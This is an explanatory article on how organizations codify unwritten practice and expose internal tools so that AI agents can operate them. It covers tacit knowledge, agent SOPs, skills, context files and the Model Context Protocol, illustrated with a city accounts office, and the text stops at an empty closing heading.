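# How organizations redesign their processes so that AI agents can operate them

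## What does it mean for an organization to be legible to AI agents?

An organization is legible to AI agents when an agent can find, read and use its procedures, data and tools without asking an insider. Most organizations are not, because they run partly on unwritten habits that staff pick up from one another, and an outside language model has access only to what is written down. Firms and public bodies are now changing this by writing down how their people do the work, opening internal tools to agents through shared protocols, and standardizing procedures so that agents can follow them. The subject belongs mostly to management and software engineering, but it also bears on a dispute about AI risk. Some people expect change to be slow because they think unwritten knowledge keeps AI from running institutions, and by extension from taking them over.

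### What an agent has to go on

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps. It calls a tool, such as a search, a database query or a program that sends mail, then reads the result and chooses the next step. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A chatbot answers a question and then waits for the user, whereas an agent reconciling last month's invoices opens the ledger, compares the entries, finds a mismatch, looks up the contract and continues until it finishes or gets stuck.

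During such a task, the model can draw on its training and its context window. In training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it, and the ability to recite facts emerges as a side effect. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* calls this "parametric memory", since the facts are stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The context window is all the text the model can refer to while it produces a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a "working memory". Instructions, documents, tool results and the agent's own earlier steps all have to fit inside it.

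Coursera's *Context window* lists a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) for Google's Gemini 3.1, or about 750,000 words. A big company's mail and files contain far more text than that. Accuracy and recall also fall as the context window fills, an effect that Anthropic calls context rot. A person or a program therefore has to choose what goes into the window.

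A company's private practices are missing from the public text that models train on. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026), a preprint from Yahoo, uses this to explain why AI agents' success on open-source software does not carry over to company software. Open-source projects document themselves by convention, and models train largely on open-source code, so they have already learned its customs. A company has its own deployment procedures, compliance policies and reasons for old design decisions, as well as team conventions that nobody has written down. More training on public text cannot supply this knowledge, because it is not public. Bakal advocates a remedy that he deployed at his own employer, but this part of his argument hardly depends on the remedy and is close to true by definition.

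A firm can make a practice available to an agent in a few ways. Someone can write it into the agent's instructions or store it where one of the agent's tools can retrieve it. The firm can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on additional data. Each method requires the practice to exist as text or data first.

### An exception that nobody wrote down

Suppose a city's accounts office has a rule that it pays no invoice without a purchase-order number. An invoice without one arrives from the landlord of the bus depot, whose lease is older than the ordering system. The office has always paid him anyway, but no document mentions this exception. A clerk in her second week, puzzled by the invoice, asks the man at the next desk and gets an answer in ten seconds.

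An agent in the same position has the rule and the invoice. It can reject the invoice, as the rule requires, but then the rent goes unpaid. It can pay on a guess or put the invoice in a queue for a person. It could also send a question if somebody has set up a channel and said whom to ask, but it would first have to recognize that the rule might have an exception, and nothing in its context suggests one.

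Guessing causes problems beyond the single error. Bakal describes how an agent's first attempt breaks a local convention, the user corrects it, and the next attempt breaks another convention and needs another correction. Each round adds failed attempts and explanations to the context window, so the model works with a steadily worse context. He points out that new engineers go through the same cycle over weeks and months, and that both cases take up senior staff's time.

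The clerk will remember the landlord next month, but the agent will not unless someone stores the answer where a later session will load it. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Canhui Liu, 2026) explains this contrast in terms of socialization. Human organizations rest on identity, trust, employment and shared habits, which newcomers grow into and agents do not. Designed components keep an agent's behaviour stable instead: prompts, memory, tools, permissions, automatic checks and records of earlier steps. A reviewing agent, for example, reviews because its prompt and permissions call for it, not because it belongs to a profession that expects it. Liu takes this difference as a starting point for theory and does not test it directly. If Liu is right, somebody has to build a counterpart to everything a newcomer would absorb from colleagues.

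### Tacit knowledge and legibility

The man at the next desk had what is usually called tacit knowledge. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, whose *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. In an article of the same year, *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi added the example of a cyclist, who keeps his balance without being able to explain how and may even hold a wrong theory of it. Explicit knowledge is the kind people can state in words, formulas or manuals, though Polanyi thought that it too always depends on some tacit understanding.

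Writers on organizations use the word more loosely, and their sense is the relevant one here. They call knowledge tacit when people use it in their work but have not put it into words, and sometimes cannot. The landlord's exception is tacit only because nobody had written it down. An experienced auditor's feeling that a certain invoice is a forgery may be tacit in Polanyi's stricter sense. Codification, which turns tacit knowledge into written rules, steps or data that others can use, plainly works for the exception but may not work for the auditor's feeling.

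In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott applied the word "legible" to societies as their governments see them. Premodern states, he argues, knew little about their subjects' land and harvests, or even who those subjects were. Officials therefore forced local customs of naming, measuring and holding land into a standard grid that the central government could record and monitor, which produced permanent surnames, uniform weights and land registers. Scott compares the result to a modern beehive. Comb in the old straw hives followed a different pattern each time, and taking the honey often meant destroying the colony. The modern hive has movable frames at fixed distances, so the beekeeper can inspect the colony, move it, and take only as much honey as it can spare.

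Much of this applies to firms and their agents. A grid of this kind leaves things out (Scott's example is the strike in which workers halt production simply by following every rule), and it also changes what it describes. A land register with the force of law creates the system of ownership that it appears to record. On a smaller scale, the accounts office could issue the landlord a purchase-order number, which would eliminate his exception instead of documenting it.

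Legibility to agents also differs from the legibility Scott describes. His officials mainly wanted information about people so that they could tax and conscript them, whereas an agent reads a procedure to carry it out. Peasants also did not ask for the land register, but firms usually choose to rewrite their procedures for agents, or at least their managers do.

### The tacit-knowledge barrier

The argument that unwritten knowledge stands in AI's way has the following premises and conclusion:

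1. Running an institution takes knowledge that is specific to that institution.
2. Much of this knowledge is unwritten.
3. Current AI learns slowly from few examples, so an agent cannot pick up the unwritten part on the job as a new employee would.
4. Therefore agents that might otherwise be transformative, or dangerous, will stall inside institutions.

This is a composite. The people who argue for parts of it lean on different premises, and not all of them accept the conclusion.

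The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that in general "much knowledge is tacit in organizations and is not written down", and that even less of it exists in a form that a model could learn passively. Developers improve an application by putting it to use, seeing where it fails and trying again. If the relevant knowledge is local, they have to repeat this process in each sector, and for complex tasks it "may even need to occur separately in different organizations". An AI company that had learned how one hospital works would then still have to learn how others do. Privacy concerns and rules on sharing data outside the organization further limit what developers can learn. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades, and tacit knowledge is one of several reasons.

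*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends the reasoning to risks. It argues that benefits and risks both arise when someone deploys a system, so the many limits outside the system apply to both, and would apply even to an AI that improved itself. It says these limits "are (and should be)" external. The claim is therefore partly a forecast and partly advice to keep the limits in place, which implies that they could be removed.

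Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, attributes the trouble to the models instead. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast, for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated the models five out of ten at them. It bothered him more that the models didn't improve with practice, as a human editor does by noticing what pleases the audience. The user could only rewrite the instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and having the next one play from written notes about what went wrong. The models did pick up his preferences within a session, but lost them when it ended. Carrying over summaries of earlier work helped only somewhat, because a coding agent would undo an improvement if the summary left out the reason for it. Patel thought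 that if AI progress had stopped that June, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

Others in the field share at least the diagnosis. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, expects useful agents to take about a decade. But Willison (2025) notes in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that Karpathy means an agent "almost like an employee or an intern", which is a much higher standard than a model running tools in a loop. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Patel at length in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* and was less sceptical on many of the points. Patel's own evidence is also limited to one small business and the models of mid-2025.

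Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does. That ability was another five to ten years away, according to an update on the Dwarkesh Podcast that December. Once AI can do this, he expects copies of a model to pool what each has learned in its own workplace, so that one system in effect learns every job. He still thinks it sensible to prepare for a misaligned superintelligence in 2028.

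Nobody knows how much of an organization's knowledge is unwritten. The market-research firm IDC (2026) asks whether the typical share is 25, 60 or 90 per cent, but does not answer. The second premise's claim that "much" of it is unwritten is therefore an impression, though a widely shared one.

### A barrier that may move

Narayanan and Kapoor recognize that the conclusion follows only if institutions stay roughly as they are. Their leading historical example is electric power. Although electric motors were already available, factories gained little from them for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned whole plants around the production line. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example to show how long such changes take, but it also shows organizations overcoming an obstacle by rebuilding themselves around the technology.

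The amount of knowledge an organization leaves unwritten may be endogenous, meaning that it depends on the organization's own reasons for writing things down. Most statements of the tacit-knowledge barrier treat it largely as given. An accounts office with no agents has little reason to write down the landlord's exception, since staff can easily ask the man at the next desk. If agents could handle the rest of its invoices, the office would have a reason to record the exception or abolish it.

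Whether the barrier shrinks as institutions adapt, and how far and how fast, is an open question. The answer depends partly on incentives and partly on the knowledge itself. The economist David Autor brought tacit knowledge into the debate about automation in 2014 under the name "Polanyi's Paradox". *Tacit knowledge and future work debate* interprets him as arguing that machines will never fully substitute for the human capacity to create and maintain such knowledge, and asks whether uncodified knowledge could be codified at all. An organization whose unwritten knowledge is mostly like the landlord's exceptions could open itself to agents quickly, while one that depends on its auditors' instincts might write down a great deal and gain little.

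Adapting may also expose an institution to capture, in which an AI system or a person using one gains effective control of its decisions without the consent of those meant to control it. Scott wrote of terrain and workers made "more legible—and hence manipulable" from the centre, but he thought the same tools were as vital to public welfare as to a would-be despot. A fraudster who wanted the accounts office to pay a false landlord once had to get past the man at the next desk. If the exception is in a file that any agent can read, the fraudster might need only the file, but the written rule might also make his false invoice easier to catch.

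## How is unwritten practice turned into instructions for agents?

Most offices already have written procedures, but the people who wrote them assumed that readers could ask a colleague about the rest. Suppose the accounts office with the bus-depot landlord has this one for paying suppliers:

> Check each invoice against the purchase order before paying. Large invoices need a senior officer's approval. Query anything unusual with the supplier. Otherwise pay promptly.

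The staff manage well with these four sentences because they know that an invoice counts as "large" above €5,000 and that a small delivery charge on top of the order is normal. They also know about the landlord.

An agent that has only the four sentences must guess at the rest. Imagine that four invoices arrive one morning:

- The landlord wants €6,200 in rent and gives no order number. The agent may write to him for a number that doesn't exist.
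- A stationer charges €412 on an order for €400. The agent may pay, or it may query the €12. It could do one this week and the other next week, because a language model can respond differently to identical instructions.
- A roofer charges €9,000, as agreed in the order. The agent has to guess whether that is large, who counts as a senior officer and how to reach one.
- A cleaning firm charges the right amount, €1,800, but gives a new bank account. Firms do change banks, so the agent may pay. If it queries the change instead, it will probably write to the address on the invoice, which is the fraudster's own address if the invoice is false.

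*Why your AI agents give inconsistent results*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing company, AWS, attributes agents' unexpected behaviour largely to gaps of this kind in their instructions. The office can close many of these gaps by rewriting the procedure, but first it has to find out what its staff know.

### Collecting what the staff know

The obvious method is to interview the experts. *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs with Codified Human Expert* (2026) describes a company that wanted an agent to design charts as well as its visualization expert did. The team interviewed the expert and turned the fixed rules into short programs, which give the same result every time. They wrote the advice that depended on judgement into the agent's prompt, such as using dashed lines for variables that had not converged. They then tested the results and repeated the cycle.

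Interviews miss whatever people forget to mention. When asked how they pay invoices, accounts staff may not mention that they pay the landlord without an order number, because this has never caused a problem. Two years of payment records would show 24 such payments to him. But the records wouldn't include the reason, so someone would still have to ask the staff.

Some vendors combine work records with interviews. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a paper by a Shanghai company about its own product, describes software that breaks each case from these sources into its context, cues, judgement, action, boundaries and outcome. The software produced 23,024 records of individual experience from 1,576 files belonging to 20 practitioners. That figure measures only output, so the records could still lack the exceptions that matter.

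*A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes how administrative staff at small tourism businesses put together a daily planning sheet. They read booking inquiries, mostly in email, and reconciled late changes. They then checked which activities and vehicles were available, assigned customers to both, and saved the finished sheet in a shared system. The tasks were routine, but they required constant judgement about incomplete messages and conflicting bookings.

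One engineer, working with AI coding tools, studied the process while staying in constant contact with the businesses. The team then divided the work among several agents. One reads the email, and others filter the bookings and put them in a standard form. More agents look up activities and transport, assemble the sheet and publish it to a shared folder, where a person can review it. A human coordinator starts the process and handles exceptions.

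Across their projects, Bandara and colleagues found that people explained more once they had a working prototype to criticize. When staff saw an early agent, they brought up exceptions and local constraints that would have been hard to capture in a conventional list of requirements. This is plausible, since a clerk who sees an agent reject the landlord's invoice will object at once. But the account comes from people who built the system and had an interest in its success.

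### Rewriting the procedure

A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a set of written steps for a recurring task. Amazon staff developed a version for AI agents, which AWS introduced in late 2025 as the "agent SOP". *Introducing Strands Agent SOPs*, published by Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source project for building agents, claims that Amazon teams use thousands of agent SOPs for work such as code review and incident response. It describes the aim as "determin-ish-tic" behaviour, between that of a fixed program and that of an agent that chooses its own steps.

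An agent SOP is a plain text file. It lists the inputs the task needs and then the steps, with constraints under each step. It may also contain worked examples and advice on common problems. The constraints use keywords from RFC 2119, a 1997 document by Scott Bradner that defined terms for stating requirements in internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement and MUST NOT an absolute prohibition. SHOULD marks a recommendation to follow unless there is a good reason not to, and MAY marks an option.

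The accounts office could rewrite its four sentences as follows. Words in code type are invented names for software tools the agent can call.

> **Pay a supplier invoice**
>
> **Input:** one invoice (required).
>
> **1. Read the invoice with** `read_invoice`**.** You MUST extract the supplier, amount, due date and bank account, and the order number if there is one. If the supplier, amount or bank account is missing, you MUST stop and ask the accounts desk.
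>
> **2. Check the bank account with** `find_supplier`**.** If it differs from the account on file, you MUST NOT pay the invoice or reply to it, because false invoices often list a new bank account. Send the case to the treasurer, who will call the supplier on the number on file.
>
> **3. Check the amount with** `find_order`**.** If the invoice exceeds the order by more than €20, you MUST stop and ask the person who placed the order.
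>
> *Edge case:* The bus-depot landlord (supplier 4471) has no order numbers, because his lease is older than the ordering system. You MUST compare his invoice with the rent in `lease_register` instead. If they differ, ask the accounts desk.
>
> *Edge case:* If any other invoice lacks an order number, you MUST NOT pay it. Send it back with `return_invoice`.
>
> **4. Get approval with** `request_approval`**.** Invoices above €5,000 MUST have the team leader's approval. Invoices above €25,000 MUST have the finance director's approval instead.
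>
> **5. Pay with** `schedule_payment`**.** You SHOULD schedule payment for the due date, but you MAY pay earlier if the supplier offers a discount for it.

An agent that follows this version finds the landlord's rent in the lease register and asks the team leader to approve the payment. It pays the stationer because €12 is within the limit. It sends the roofer's invoice to the team leader. It holds the cleaning firm's invoice and passes it to the treasurer, who telephones the real firm.

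The rewrite has also created rules. Nobody in the office had set a limit of €20. The staff had only a rough sense of what was unusual and may not have agreed about it. *Notes2Skills* (2026), a paper on turning scientists' laboratory notebooks into instructions for agents, warns against removing such vagueness automatically. An ambiguous note may record a question that the scientist has not settled, and a definite instruction would then misrepresent it. The paper's method therefore keeps each instruction linked to the original note and to how certain its author was. Where the accounts staff disagree about what is unusual, the instructions should tell the agent to ask someone.

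Capital letters in an instruction don't guarantee that an agent will follow it either. In AWS's demonstration, an agent for a fictional charity writes two thank-you letters for the same $450 donation, the first without an SOP and the second with one. The SOP has six steps and dozens of constraints, including a required closing phrase, "Happy reading". The second letter ends with that phrase and has the warmer tone the charity wanted. But its paragraph on the donation's impact gives only one figure, 90 books, although the SOP requires at least two, and the letter has an empty placeholder where the newsletter link should be. AWS presents the letter as a success, which is probably fair for a thank-you letter.

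The same slip could be expensive with payments. A MUST instruction is only text in the model's context window, so an office that wants to be certain no agent pays €30,000 without approval has to build the limit into the payment software. The written rule then mainly keeps the agent from attempting payments that the software would block.

The agent has the whole SOP from the start of the task. A developer puts it into the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, or a user calls it up by name. Staff can write an SOP by hand or describe the task to a model supplied with the format's specification. Strands Agents reports that the model can produce a first draft in seconds. That draft can include the landlord only if the person describing the task remembers him.

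People keep an SOP current largely by watching where it fails. Strands Agents suggests running a draft in one session and returning to another to revise it. An SOP can also require the agent to record each step, which makes it easier to find the instruction that caused a mistake. Good design can avoid some upkeep. The payment procedure refers to the lease register instead of stating the rent, so when the rent rises in January, someone has to update only the register.

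### Packaging procedures as skills

An office can give an agent the full text of one procedure, but the text of two hundred would fill the context window with instructions irrelevant to the task. To avoid this, the office can write them as skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and resources that an agent loads only when a task requires them. Anthropic created the skill format and published it as an open standard in December 2025.

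A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the file to begin with a name and a description of what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow in any form, though the specification recommends numbered steps, examples of inputs and outputs, and common edge cases. The folder can also hold reference documents, templates and programs.

Loading happens in three stages, which Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares to reading a manual's table of contents, then a chapter, then an appendix. For the accounts office it would go like this:

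1. When the agent starts, it loads only the name and description of every skill, at about 100 tokens each.
2. An invoice arrives. The agent matches it to the description of the payment skill and reads the full SKILL.md, which should stay under 5,000 tokens.
3. The invoice comes from the landlord, so the agent opens a separate file on leases. It would never open this file for the stationer.

Two hundred descriptions take up roughly 20,000 tokens, while 200 full procedures of 5,000 tokens each would fill the million-token context window of some current models.

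The saving depends on the descriptions. If the payment skill's description mentions only "supplier invoices" and the landlord's letter is headed "Rent demand", the agent may not connect the two, and would then never read the exception. Agent Skills therefore recommends including specific keywords, and gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description.

A skill can include programs for steps that should be done the same way every time. Anthropic's skill for PDF documents includes one that extracts every field from a form, and the agent can run it without loading the program or the document into its context. The accounts office could use a similar program to compare the invoice with the order.

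Bakal includes more in a skill than the standard requires. In his version for Yahoo, each skill contains its purpose, procedure, tools, descriptive data, rules on what the agent may do, pointers to the next skill, and "validators", programs that check the result against the company's standards. Yahoo deployed 87 such skills. In the accounts office, a validator could confirm that every payment over €5,000 has an approval on record before the agent closes the case.

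Anyone who knows the work can write a skill, since the format needs no programming. Anthropic advises running the agent on typical tasks first and adding instructions only where it struggles. It also suggests asking the agent to record its successful approaches and mistakes in the skill as it works. An office that follows this advice uses the agent's failures to decide which unwritten knowledge to write down, and doesn't have to document what the model already does well. However, a rare exception stays undocumented until it comes up.

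OpenAI's *How AI-native companies turn workflows into operating capability* (September 2026) describes how Basis, a startup that makes AI agents for accounting firms, changed its onboarding. Basis demonstrated its process for a new employee's first day once and turned it into a skill with a trigger, known steps, the necessary tools and a definition of "done". OpenAI's agent Codex now introduces the company's main concepts and sets up software on the employee's computer. The human-resources team handles unusual cases and adds recurring questions to the skill before the next group arrives. First-day onboarding reportedly takes 30 minutes instead of two hours.

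The same article describes two workflows for less settled work. At Clay, which makes software for sales teams, knowledge about each customer was spread across email, calls, chat and sales records. One employee gave each of her accounts its own folder and agent, which reviews the sources and updates the folder overnight. In the morning, another agent turns the updates into a short to-do list with the evidence attached. Clay estimates that this saves her about an hour of sorting messages each night. The agents do most of the upkeep because the folder records a changing situation.

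Exa Labs, which provides web search for AI agents, wanted other developers to include its search tool in their products. Finding opportunities and acting on them followed a regular sequence, so the company wrote it down for Codex. The agent looks for promising projects, gathers background, writes the code, tests it and prepares weekly updates. People decide which opportunities matter and review everything before release.

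All of this comes from OpenAI, which sells the agent that the three companies use and chose which companies to describe. They are also startups close to the AI business, with few old systems and staff who probably like working this way, so the city accounts office would have a harder time than they did.

### Context files

A context file is a short document, such as AGENTS.md, that an agent reads at the start of every session in a code repository (the store of a software project's files and their history). Because the agent reads it whatever the task, it suits facts that apply to all of the work. The accounts office could keep a similar page that records when its financial year starts and which system holds the authoritative ledger.

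The AGENTS.md format grew out of work by OpenAI, Google and several smaller companies, and according to its website, more than 60,000 open-source projects use it. It has no required fields, but files typically contain the commands for installing and testing the software, the preferred code style and the rules for submitting changes. The website recommends adding anything else "you'd tell a new teammate". A large project can have one file for each part. The agent then follows the file nearest to the code it is editing, although a user's direct instruction overrides all of them.

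Developers write these files, often starting from a model's draft. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam et al., 2026) examined 278 cases in which a model had to produce a section that developers had already written. The model preserved the developers' full intent in 19.4% of cases and missed the section altogether in another 19.4%. In the remaining 61.2%, it preserved only part of the intent, typically keeping the general purpose but dropping particular conditions or constraints. A draft payment procedure that kept the rule about order numbers but left out the landlord would belong to this last group, and it would look sensible to a reader who didn't know about him.

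Agents generally treat context files as true, so mistakes in them can spread into the agents' work. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) compared context files from 3,346 open-source projects with the code. They checked 41,090 statements about where files and folders were, and estimated that 2.2% were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the README files the same projects wrote for people. When moving code made a statement false, developers corrected it 61% of the time, mostly in the same change.

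Rules were less reliable. Ghimire and Damian also tested 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day developers wrote them down, and nearly all of those stayed broken. The developers had often described the design they wanted instead of the one they had. A finance manager could easily do the same by writing "we never pay without an order number" in an office that pays its rent every month without one. An agent would then find payments in the ledger that contradict the rule.

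Studies appear to disagree about how often developers revise these files. Shanto and colleagues found only one recorded modification for 40.4% of the files they analysed, whereas *Agent READMEs* (2025) concludes that developers actively edit context files, much as they edit a program's configuration. The results may differ partly because Shanto and colleagues took their histories from a collection of changes that coding agents had submitted, which would miss many edits that people made directly.

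Developers who do revise the files seem to follow the same pattern as people who write skills. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of 99 practitioners by Cai and colleagues, in which respondents said they changed rules mainly to correct an AI's errors, usually by adding another prohibition. Developers rarely remove old instructions, so the files grow. Ghimire and Damian also cite a census of popular repositories in which 74% of the instructions had no stated reason. Patel's trouble with summaries that left out why he had made a change suggests the problems this can cause. If the payment procedure left out the reason for the landlord's exemption, nobody could tell whether to keep the exemption under a new lease.

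Projects that use several AI tools can also end up with conflicting instructions, because each tool may look for a different file. Dawarich, a program for recording location history, names one program for checking code formatting in AGENTS.md and a different one in CLAUDE.md. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic in different files and found diverging guidance in 16.1% of them. Some of these differences may be deliberate, but an agent can't tell which.

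### Meta's data pipeline

In April 2026 Meta described how it had used AI to write context files for one of its systems, a large data-processing pipeline. The pipeline has more than 4,100 files in three programming languages, spread over four repositories (three elsewhere in the article). Adding a data field means changing six subsystems that have to stay consistent. Before this work, context files covered only about 5% of the code. Agents working on the rest explored and guessed, and often produced code that compiled but was subtly wrong.

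Meta gave the job of documentation to agents too, in a single session with more than 50 specialized tasks. Two agents mapped the code. Eleven analysts then read every file and answered five questions about each module:

1. What does the module configure?
2. How do engineers commonly modify it?
3. Which patterns that are not obvious cause builds to fail?
4. How does it depend on other modules?
5. What "tribal knowledge" do the code comments contain?

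Two writer agents turned the answers into context files. Other agents criticized the files over three rounds, corrected them, filled gaps and tried out more than 55 sample requests. This produced 59 context files of 25 to 35 lines. Each lists commands to copy, the three to five most important files, non-obvious patterns and references to related files. Agents load a context file only when it is relevant. In that respect, Meta's files are more like skills than an ordinary AGENTS.md.

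The analysts found more than 50 patterns that Meta's engineers had not documented, most usefully through the fifth question. One concerns identifiers marked "deprecated", which normally means that programmers should stop using them and can often delete them later. In this pipeline, nobody may ever delete them, because compatibility with older data depends on them. An agent asked to tidy the code would have good reason to remove them, since the label doesn't indicate this exception.

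In another pattern, one stage of the pipeline gives a data field a temporary name and a later stage renames it. An agent that reads only one stage sees a valid name and has no reason to look for another. If it uses the wrong name, the code generation step fails silently, so the agent gets no error message to help it find the mistake.

The agents worked from code and its comments, so this knowledge must have left traces there, although Meta is right that none of it "had been written down before" as documentation. The landlord's exception leaves similar traces in the payment ledger. An agent reading files could not have recovered a practice that existed only in conversation.

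In preliminary tests on six tasks, agents with the new files used roughly 40% fewer tool calls and tokens. Meta also reports that guidance on complex work now takes about 30 minutes, instead of about two days of research and conversations with engineers. These are the company's own figures, and six tasks is a very small sample. Fewer tool calls show that the agents searched less, not that they made fewer mistakes. Meta says all 59 files together take up less than 0.1% of a modern context window, but at its own estimate of about 1,000 tokens each, they would fill about 6% of a million-token window. The smaller percentage roughly fits a single file. Meta also disputes academic findings that AI-written context files make agents less successful, because those tests used well-known public code.

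Meta regards an outdated context file as worse than none, so every few weeks automated jobs check that everything the files refer to still exists, look for gaps, review the files critically again and make repairs. These jobs can easily detect a moved file, but a new convention that engineers have only begun to follow is harder to detect. Meta is still investigating whether the system can pick up such conventions from recent code and code review discussions.

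## How do protocols let agents operate internal tools?

The accounts office's payment procedure requires the agent to call `find_supplier`, `schedule_payment` and a few other tools. A language model only produces text, so another program, which developers call a connector, has to send the model's requests to the supplier register or the payment system and return the results.

### The connector problem

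Without a shared standard, each AI application needs a separate connector for each internal system it uses. Suppose the office has three AI applications (a chat assistant, an invoice agent and a report writer) and five systems (the ledger, supplier register, order system, lease register and email). If every application uses every system, the office needs 3 × 5 = 15 connectors. With a standard, each application and each system needs only one piece of software that implements it, for a total of 3 + 5 = 8. In general, M applications and N systems need up to M × N connectors without a standard and M + N pieces of software with one.

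The gap widens as the office adds systems, since a sixth would require three more connectors without a shared protocol but only one more piece of software with one. An office with only one AI application would need six pieces of software instead of five connectors. It may still have less to write itself, because other companies can write most of the pieces. The maker of the chat assistant writes its side once for all customers, and the maker of a popular ledger program can do the same. The office then has to write software only for systems that nobody else has, such as its lease register.

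The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which a program offers tools and data to any compatible AI application. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presents it as a remedy for the custom work that every new data source required. The standard defines the format of messages but not their meaning. If the ledger lists the bus-depot landlord under his company's name and the lease register lists him under his surname, the agent still needs to find out that both entries refer to the same man, even if both systems follow MCP perfectly.

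### How an agent calls a tool

MCP divides the work among three kinds of program. The host is the AI application that people use, such as Claude Desktop. A server connects to a system, such as the ledger, and offers some of that system's functions as tools. Inside the host, a separate client handles the connection to each server.

Each tool has a definition. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, requires a name and an input schema, which sets out what information the tool takes and in what form. A description in ordinary language explains what the tool does. The office's payment tool might have this simplified definition:

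```json
{
  "name": "schedule_payment",
  "description": "Schedule payment of a supplier invoice. Invoices above €5,000 need an approval number from request_approval.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "invoice_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Invoice number in the ledger"
      },
      "pay_on": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Payment date, as YYYY-MM-DD"
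      },
      "approval_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Approval number, if required"
      }
    },
    "required": ["invoice_id", "pay_on"]
  }
}
```

The model uses the description to decide when to use the tool, as it does with a skill. The schema requires the invoice number and date, while the approval number is optional. It has no field for the amount or the bank account. The server looks those up in the office's own records, so an agent that misreads a false invoice can't send the money to a new account.

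Paying the landlord's rent of €6,200 would then go like this:

1. The client sends the payment server a `tools/list` request. The server returns its definitions, and the host puts them in the model's context window.
2. After checking the rent against the lease register, the model writes a request to use `schedule_payment`, with the invoice number and a date.
3. The client sends this to the server as a `tools/call` request.
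4. The server finds that the invoice exceeds €5,000 and has no approval number. It returns an error that states the rule.
5. The host adds the error to the context window. The model calls `request_approval`, the team leader approves, and the model repeats its first call with the approval number.
6. The server schedules the payment and returns a confirmation.

The specification calls the error in step 4 a tool execution error and recommends passing such errors to the model, which can often correct its request and retry. A model is less likely to be able to fix protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and the specification treats these separately. A well-written execution error gives the agent the office's rule when the rule applies and enforces the limit in software.

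Besides tools, MCP servers can supply documents and data, called resources, for the agent to read. A server could also provide an SOP one step at a time.

### Who decides what an agent may do

An office can limit its agents at several points. The first is the host, which in the Model Context Protocol controls clients' connection permissions and enforces consent requirements. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the application show which tools the model has and ask for confirmation. Because these recommendations use the word SHOULD, a host can run calls without asking and still comply. Few offices would want a clerk to confirm every look-up in the supplier register. Asking only before payments would be more useful, since people who confirm hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them.

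The server must also check all inputs, control access and limit how often clients can call its tools. A request can carry credentials that allow only a defined set of actions, called a scope, and the server can list only the tools within that scope. The office could limit an agent that answers suppliers' questions to a scope that includes `find_order` but not `schedule_payment`. The server would then leave the payment tool off that agent's list, and it should reject the call if the agent tried it anyway.

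A server can also request input from the user in the middle of a call. Before paying the landlord, it might return a request to confirm "€6,200 to supplier 4471". The host shows this request to the clerk, then sends the call again with the clerk's answer. Supabase, a company that hosts databases, plans to use this feature to have users confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

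A tool's definition can include notes on how the tool behaves. The specification requires clients to treat these notes as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a malicious author could describe the tools falsely.

### From Anthropic to a foundation

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as an internal project at Anthropic, which released it on 25 November 2024 with ready-made servers for systems such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. The payments company Block was among the first to adopt it. Within a year, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot also supported it, so a firm could write one server and use it with competing companies' models.

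In *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), Anthropic announced on 9 December that it was giving ownership of the protocol to a new fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded the Agentic AI Foundation, which also took over AGENTS.md and Block's agent software, goose. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), its top-tier members are the three founders, Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. The second tier includes Oracle, Salesforce and SAP, whose products hold many firms' accounts and customer records.

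Anthropic says the project's maintainers still make the technical decisions. The donation reduces the risk that one AI company will change the standard to suit its own products. But the standard still isn't independent of the industry, since six of the eight top-tier members sell AI models or the computing services that run them.

At the time of the donation, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the main development kits. By July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project was reporting close to half a billion downloads a month, although the newer figure appears to cover more programming languages. Downloads don't reliably measure use inside organizations, because automated systems can download the same kit many times. Honeycomb, which makes software-monitoring tools, measures use of its own product more directly and reports that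 agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

### The 2026 revision

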